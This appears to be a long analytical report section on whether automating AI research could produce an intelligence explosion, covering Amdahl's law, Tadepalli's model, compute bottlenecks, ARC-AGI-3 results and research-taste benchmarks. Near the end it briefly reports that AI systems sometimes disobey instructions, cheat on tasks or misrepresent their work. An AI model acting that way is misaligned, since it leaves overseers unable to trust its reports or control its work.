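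The mathematics shows that introspective programs exist, but not that they improve quickly or that current AI falls short of a threshold. Jiang Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the threshold as a hypothesis based on an analogy. The hypothesis is hard to test because they have no measure of complexity that would show how far a given system is from the threshold. Their claim that virtually all current systems are only weak self-improvers is also debatable, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's modified agents kept making progress after a fixed improver had slowed down.

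The proposal also matters less for a singularity than it may seem to, because it concerns a system that improves itself without outside help, and recursive self-improvement doesn't require that. A model could design its successor without knowing its own weights, just as human researchers have improved AI without a full description of their own brains.

A simpler explanation fits the experiments at least as well. Programs made large gains when they had a reliable way to check which changes were good, such as the result of a game or a set of coding tests. Jiang Zhang and colleagues give part of this explanation when they stress the need for outside feedback. No procedure can recognise every improvement in advance, so even a perfectly introspective program would usually need such tests, and it would also need skill. EURISKO could change its own control loop, but every change broke it, which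 Lenat blamed on its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

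## How much of AI research must machines do before progress sustains itself?

None of the programs in these experiments did all of AI research, but a program could do more of it than they did and still need people for the rest. One can ask what share of research tasks AI can do, rather than whether it is narrow or general, and how large that share must be before progress speeds up by itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), nine economists define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI systems are enough to sustain without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. They distinguish this from full automation, since even fully automated research slows down if *r*, the returns to research effort, is below 1. The economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it differently. Two of them explain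 in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that some people use the term for any feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the simplest estimate of how much partial automation speeds up work. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before. The total time falls to 1 − *a* of what it was, so the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. If AI takes over 90 days of a 100-day project, 10 days remain and the project goes ten times faster. Automating 50% of the work makes it at most 2 times faster, and automating 99% makes it at most 100 times faster. The gain is smaller if AI still needs some time for its share. If it does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes about 5.3 times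 faster.

By this law, a tool that does 5% of the work can speed up research by at most about 5%, however good it is. That supports the sceptic's premise for single narrow programs.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating any fixed share of the work short of all of it. Automating 99.9%, for example, can speed up research by at most 1,000 times. But if AI takes over more of the work as it improves, the limit rises, and if it rises fast enough, progress can keep accelerating before research is fully automated.

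### Capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, models this process in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Many earlier models measure research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, extra copies of an AI don't help with a task it can't do.

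The model uses these quantities:

- *L* is the number of human researchers, and *Z* is the amount of compute available for running AI researchers. Both stay fixed.
- *A* is the level of AI technology, which has no natural unit.
- α is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The human-only share is 1 − α.
- ν is efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.
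- *X* = ν*Z* is the total amount of AI work, counted in human researchers.
- *R* is research output, which depends on all the tasks together.
- σ measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, which means that every task remains essential.

With unlimited AI work, research output can't exceed *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where *L* is what the human researchers could produce alone, α is the share of tasks automated, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes the exponent 1/0.39, or about 2.56. At 50%, 90% and 99% automation, the ceilings are then about 6, 370 and 130,000 times *L*.

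The case of 90% automation shows why they are so much higher. The human researchers all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people, which is Amdahl's factor of 10. The unlimited supply of automated work also partly makes up for the shortage of human work, which contributes another factor of about 37. For example, a laboratory with too few people who can tell a good idea from a bad one could have AI test many more ideas.

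Tadepalli took σ = 0.61 from an economic model of AI automation and acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for AI research. If σ is 0.5, a value other economists have used, the ceiling at 90% automation falls from 370 to 100.

A fixed stock of chips can't supply unlimited AI work, so actual output is lower. The table applies Tadepalli's formula to different amounts of AI work, again in multiples of what the human staff could produce alone.

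| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work equal to 10 times the human staff | AI work equal to 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI work | Unlimited AI work, by Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 130,000 | 100 |

At 50% automation, a hundredfold increase in AI work raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because the tasks that people must still do limit the rest. If the AI can do ten times as much work as the human staff, raising automation from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the people and the AI together can do only 11 times the work of the people alone, no matter which tasks the AI has learned.

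### When progress accelerates

To find out whether progress would keep speeding up, Tadepalli uses a standard equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ*R*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*R*^λ/*A*^β. Progress therefore accelerates if *R*^λ rises faster than *A*^β, meaning that research output grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

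Tadepalli then assumes that better technology improves both capability and efficiency at a steady rate. The human-only share is *A*^(−μ), so a 1% rise in *A* cuts it by about μ%. Efficiency is *cA*^η, where *c* is a constant, so the same 1% rise increases AI work by about η%. It also raises the human ceiling by about μ/(1 − σ)%. In the long run, research output grows at the slower of these two rates. An explosion therefore requires both of the following:

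- **Efficiency returns:** λη/β is above 1.
- **Capability returns:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) is above 1.

Both numbers resemble *r*. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI work doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI gets very fast at its own tasks, but the human tasks shrink too slowly and eventually make up most of the total. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more tasks, but a nearly fixed amount of AI work has to cover them all.

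The human-only share *A*^(−μ) keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so people always do some of the research in this model. An explosion is still possible, and *A* can even become infinite in finite time. Earlier analyses, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assumed that AI had already automated AI research. On Tadepalli's assumptions, an explosion depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks compared with how fast ideas get harder to find, and there is no particular share at which it begins.

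### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For research effort, he used the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he combined four estimates, which average about 2.5-fold growth a year. On the logarithmic scale that the model requires, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires slightly more than 2.

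The four estimates differ widely. One, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, is a gain of 3.22 times a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well on small and large models, is a total gain of 2.6 times between 2012 and 2023. Efficiency returns would be about 1.36 using the first estimate alone and about 0.1 using the second alone.

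Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated AI's capability from its time horizon. He assumed that AI can do every task up to that length and none that are longer, and he used timed tasks to estimate how much research work consists of tasks of each length. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so a human-only share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to software and left out the part that came from more compute.

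The result is capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling by a factor of about 11. Even Amdahl's law, the case where σ is 0, does not rule out an explosion in this model. The ceiling would then rise only as much as the human-only share fell, by a factor of about 2.5. That is still more than 2, and capability returns would be about 1.35.

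These figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations in which he varied all the inputs, and the 95% intervals include failure for both conditions:

| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | – | – | – | 49% |

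An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this share reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs and is not the probability of an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, because efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

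The capability estimate has weaknesses that the simulations only partly account for. Tadepalli's main figure for the distribution of task lengths comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took a person 18.5 hours. When he included tasks longer than one hour, the result implied that each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. An experienced researcher may take ten minutes to decide which of three ideas deserves a month of computing time, and that decision could be harder to automate than a day of programming.

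### Diminishing returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the same feedback in two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they amount to a larger workforce. That workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

The first step could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI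 as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, which may well be false at first.

Chan and colleagues list four kinds of friction that could stop the second step from sustaining itself: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

For diminishing returns, they use the estimates of *r* in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). An *r* above 1 would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1, and one of those runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

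Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Their averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times faster than at the start.

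A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli, like most economists who use this equation, assumes instead that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and *r* is unchanged, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. The exact value of λ therefore matters less than whether *r* is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about the estimates of *r*. They measured research effort mainly by counting papers in each area, which leaves out ideas from other areas. Language models, for instance, commonly use a design feature that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. Chan and colleagues add that compute grew rapidly during the same period, so some of the progress attributed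 to researchers may have required the extra compute. If so, *r* would be lower with compute fixed. The estimates could also be too low, because most of them ignore improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning and better tools for agents.

### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute those researchers need for experiments or for training new models. This is the most important omission from his 49% figure, because he says experimental compute may be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

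A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would face the same limit as Yudkowsky's sped-up researchers, whose computers stayed the same. How much the limit slows them down depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case in which more researchers can partly make up for limited compute. They estimated that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, based on how AI companies divide their spending between chips and staff. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. This divides the estimates of *r* by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows down.

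In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how well research labour and compute can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of staff and compute changed as wages rose and computation got cheaper. Their measure, also called σ, compares labour with experimental compute, while Tadepalli's compares research tasks. If σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, a lack of compute eventually stops the acceleration, unless ideas get easier to find as technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

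Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Counting compute in the ordinary way gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour could easily replace compute. Counting the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour could hardly replace experiments at all. The answers differ because computation got cheaper but the largest models became so much larger that a single full-size experiment became more expensive.

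Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second result, because it makes the number of full-size experiments constant.

More efficient software may not let a laboratory run more useful experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given size, and twice as many AI researchers. But it can also train a larger model. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest model, the laboratory can run only as many as before.

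So a lot depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a laboratory can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might get better at this. But some improvements, such as the transformer, give large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute.

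Even a strict limit on compute would allow a big one-time speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a formula equivalent to a σ of about 0.83 between labour and compute. With this value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, after which it would stop accelerating.

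Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check fills part of the gap. This suits much of AI research, where an agent can change code and measure the result, better than it suits biology, where tests are slower and more expensive.

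### Time

Finally, training time slows self-improvement. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a new model can't help design its successor until it exists. The equations of Chan and colleagues and of Tadepalli treat improvement as continuous, so they omit this delay. In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. Developers can improve a model between training runs, and more efficient methods might shorten the runs, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

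Ord studied what happens when each round of improvement takes a definite amount of time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so growth can't become infinite by then, however much each round achieves. A true mathematical singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Ord considers this very unlikely. He thinks growth would more plausibly accelerate as machines replaced people, settle at a fast exponential rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off.

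This limit rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but not a dramatic acceleration. If each round took three months and made AI ten times more capable by some measure, four rounds would make it 10,000 times more capable within a year.

A related problem, Ho and Whitfill point out, is that the standard equation doesn't limit how much research can be done in parallel. It implies that enough AI researchers would achieve any amount of progress almost at once. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

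### The assumptions that decide the result

Estimates of how much automation is enough can differ enormously depending on whether the tasks only people can do hold back the rest. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of the wider economy that assumes no such bottlenecks, in which explosive growth requires AI to automate only 13% of tasks. With bottlenecks, 13% would not be enough by itself, though the model's creators also found that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them. In AI research, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup from automating 13% of tasks to about 15%.

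If tasks can become bottlenecks, the outcome depends on whether AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks at the same rate. Tadepalli's capability estimate holds up fairly well under a single pessimistic assumption. Setting σ to 0 lowers capability returns to about 1.35, and using the lower figure for automation per doubling of the time horizon lowers them to about 1.37. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.54, which makes an explosion impossible in the model even if efficiency grows very fast.

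The assumption about compute could overturn the result by itself, because Tadepalli's efficiency returns are so close to 1 that even a modest dependence on experiments would push them below it. If experiments mattered as much as Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds figure implies, efficiency would have to grow about three times as fast as he estimates. METR's note on the economists' models also lists data, compute and experiments as possible bottlenecks, and adds that AI may get better only at particular research skills. The two economists don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

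Adaptability also matters because research tasks keep changing, whereas Tadepalli's model has a fixed range of them. AI that learned new tasks quickly could keep shrinking the share of research that only people can do. But if people had to do each new task until engineers had gathered enough examples to train a model on it, that share might stop falling at, say, 5%. Research output could then never exceed 20 times the human level under Amdahl's law, or about 2,200 times with Tadepalli's σ. Acceleration would end at that limit, although even a 20-fold increase might be too fast for people to predict or steer.

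## How adaptable are the AI systems of 2026, and how much AI research do they do?

How much AI research people still have to do depends partly on how quickly AI can learn unfamiliar things. Most AI tests measure skill instead, so in 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning and published an accompanying set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

### From puzzles to games without instructions

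Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This takes a person about 30 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, recounts the puzzles' history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the winner of the first contest solved about 20% of them by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately did badly and still do. Scores rose when developers let models reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on these puzzles and 90.4% on a harder sequel, ARC-AGI-2.

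Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the same colours ARC uses for those numbers.

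In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers gave these different mechanics from the 25 public ones.

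To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical good human player needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. If the human needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matched people on the first three and then got stuck would score 40%. One that finished only the first level, using five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.3%. So a very low score can mean that an AI made some progress but learned slowly.

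The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because it tested each one on ten members of the public and kept only the games in which at least two people finished every level. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The rise from 0.5% to 62.7%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in Alberto's newsletter. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores are on private games, with a standard set-up meant to treat every company's models alike.

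With OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI had found the reason for the difference in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. After every action, the standard set-up deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up also dropped the oldest part. A picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, there was room for only 42 pictures. Some levels take a person about 50 moves, so the set-up could drop the beginning of a level before the model reached the end.

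OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old text, used "compaction", in which the model continues from a summary. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction. The adapter helped far more than extra reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", while its best score without the adapter was 62.7%. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since those figures come from different set-ups. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%.

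OpenAI's memory settings contain no strategy for any game, and they worked on private games that the model had not seen. This suggests that the adapter didn't simply give Astra help with the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer. An earlier hand-made set-up from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, because it relied on a strategy from human experts that suited only some games.

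Astra also learned from surprisingly little experience. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20.

Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the objects in each game, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it faced a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This resembles research on a small scale, since researchers also build a model of something unfamiliar, test its predictions and correct it.

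These results show far more adaptability than DQN had, which could not cope when someone moved its paddle a few pixels. If the inability to adapt is what limited both earlier machines and today's, that obstacle has become much smaller, at least in games. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so an AI can eventually find out whether it was right. People outside the companies also cannot tell how much the models practised on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic has not explained the jump to 30%, that targeted training is a plausible reason, and that independent tests suggest narrower gains.

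### Learning with fixed weights

Astra's weights did not change during the games, so everything it learned was in its notes, saved reasoning and record of moves. A person who plays fifty unfamiliar games probably gets better at learning the fifty-first, but a model with fixed weights does so only if its notes carry over and happen to be useful.

Notes are easy to write, take effect immediately, and can be read by another copy of the model. But they hold only what the model can put into words, a limitation they share with the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s. Long contexts partly avoid this problem by keeping the original experience. But they eventually fill up, and OpenAI says that models perform slightly worse as the context fills. Compaction makes room by discarding detail, so the model has to predict which details it will need.

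Retraining changes a model's weights. Its quickest form is test-time training, in which a program adjusts its network to each new problem during the test. This technique raised the best contest score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. An NVIDIA team used it to win the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 24%, with a small model that the team had also trained on artificial puzzles. Both entries were specialised for ARC. They show that updating the weights can help with an unfamiliar puzzle, but they don't show that a general model can safely keep learning this way for months.

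Adaptation is usually slower. A developer collects examples from a field, builds an automatic way to check answers, and trains the next version of the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether they are right. Supplying both is expensive, so companies will start with the most profitable fields. The paper was written before the jump in scores, and its claim that models remain tied to what developers trained them on now looks too strong for games, but it still describes how models acquire lasting skills.

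Fixed weights make a model less capable at AI research, but developers can partly work around this. Researchers record much of what they learn in code, papers and experiment logs, which a model can read. A new model can also learn the old one's lessons. The delay is a bigger problem. If training takes three months, a lesson that doesn't fit in the notes can't be used until the next model is ready.

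People have also had to manage the retraining, but AI may be taking over some of that work. Alberto reports that OpenAI said in a livestream that GPT-5.6 Sol had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. This is a direct example of one model helping to make another, though the claim is OpenAI's own and leaves open how much of the method came from people.

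### How much research the companies have handed over

Anthropic has published the most specific figures on how much AI research AI systems do. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A stricter measure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. By Anthropic's count, this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

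The difference between 80% and 26% makes sense because writing code is only one step in research. OpenAI and Google have said only that they use AI in nearly all their technical work, and that use could range from checking spelling to running experiments.

Even 26% does not imply a large speed-up. If that share measures working time and AI did that work instantly, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The benefit may be larger than this, because AI could also do work that people would never have had time for. But the tasks that a company hands over first are probably the easiest ones for AI.

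The rate of change matters more for runaway self-improvement than AI's present share of the work. At Anthropic, the share of work led by people fell from 99% to 74% in five months. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, which would have cut the human share to about 34% over the same period. His more pessimistic figure of 30% per doubling would have cut it to about 65%. The comparison is rough because his estimate concerns what AI can do, and a company may keep people in charge of work that AI could manage. But it suggests that the handover at Anthropic has been slower than his optimistic estimate.

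Nobody outside the company can properly check these numbers. Tadepalli complains that each developer reports different statistics, and that it is unclear whether they are the ones that matter for predicting an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports that include how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need those figures to estimate whether progress could sustain itself.

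Other evidence shows that AI systems are capable but unreliable. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where the bar is usually lower than at the conference itself. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A supervisor who has to check everything for hidden cheating saves much less time than the 26% figure suggests.

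### How long a task can AI finish?

METR provides an outside measure, the time horizon, based on software and research tasks. According to Tadepalli, the length of tasks that the leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 AI could complete only research tasks lasting seconds, and that the best systems now complete some that take experts hours or days. They report that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could complete projects lasting months by mid-2028.

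Such an extrapolation depends heavily on the doubling rate. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work, which is between three and four doublings from a 40-hour task. Those doublings would take about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Predictions about projects lasting months also go far beyond Tadepalli's data, which stop at 18.5 hours. And a model that succeeds half the time is useful only if someone can easily tell its successes from its failures. A test suite can do this for code, but it is hard to check a conclusion about which line of research to drop.

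### Research taste

Many researchers expected "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and experiments, to be the hardest part of their work to automate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews the lead researcher conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can easily produce many. One PhD student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience have trouble telling them apart.

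The online essay *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides taste into two parts: strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to solve it. The evidence on tactical taste changed sharply in October 2026 with *TasteVal*, from P-Zero Research. *TasteVal* gave models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile instructions. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent carried them out, and the model interpreted the results and proposed more. Every model used the same coding agent, so skill at programming gave no model an advantage. For comparison, 24 human researchers worked on the problems with the same computing budgets.

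The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline when each had 40 hours on a graphics chip. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), it could match the human result with less than half the experimental compute, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. By this measure, the efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Doubling every three months gives an eightfold gain over nine months, but the researchers' range of 1.7 to 5 months for the doubling time allows a gain of about 3.5-fold to nearly 40-fold.

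This result bears on whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion. A researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips, so improving taste partly makes up for a fixed supply. But every TasteVal problem fits on a single chip, so the result doesn't show whether the same judgement works for experiments near the size of the largest models. Exame also reports that the models' final results improved much more slowly than their efficiency, meaning how little compute they needed to reach a good result. Final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of the same acceleration.

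TasteVal attributes the progress to shallow and moderate optimisation, not novel ideas. The researchers chose all eight problems, and each was easy to check, so the test does not measure strategic taste.

Anthropic has tried to measure models' research taste with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Researchers themselves agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest did no better than guessing. With only 92 pairs, even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic had to let its judges discuss the proposals and then discard the unclear cases, because without this the answers matched other researchers' opinions only 53% of the time. If experts hardly agree about which ideas are promising, a model's disagreement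 with them is weak evidence that it has bad taste. Carrying out the proposals to see which ones worked would be a better test, but it would take much longer.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*. In May he had given 2027 a chance of about 30%. He changed his forecast partly because of TasteVal, and he also cited recent mathematical results that seemed creative to him. Clark knows the systems well, but his company makes the model that came first on TasteVal. Going from designing small experiments to producing a successor without people is also a large step.

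### Why the researchers disagree

In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, so the group disagreed mainly about how hard it would be and how fast it would go.

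People at the companies said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that these companies depend on investors and so have good reason to exaggerate. Several participants said that academics face pressure too, because talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a university career. The division between the camps was not strict, and one professor expected AI to search through the many choices that go into training a model and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

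It would be a mistake to draw conclusions from how many interviewees held each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed to take part, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations. Those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before any of the 2026 results. Some participants described the AI of the time as able to handle programming tasks that take one or two hours, and those who expected experimental judgement to remain an obstacle had not seen a model beat human researchers at it.

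### What is present and what is missing

Today's systems can do many kinds of tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and completed the game Pokémon FireRed, and the same model writes software. Earlier programs had only one of these skills at a time. Today's systems still have gaps, which can be hard to predict. One example is Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which turned out to be largely due to problems with memory.

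The best model can learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs, if the rules are fixed and it can keep track of what it has done. It can't yet turn a long series of such experiences into lasting skill without notes or retraining, and developers still run most of that process. Nobody has shown that a model can learn as quickly when the goal is unclear and feedback takes months.

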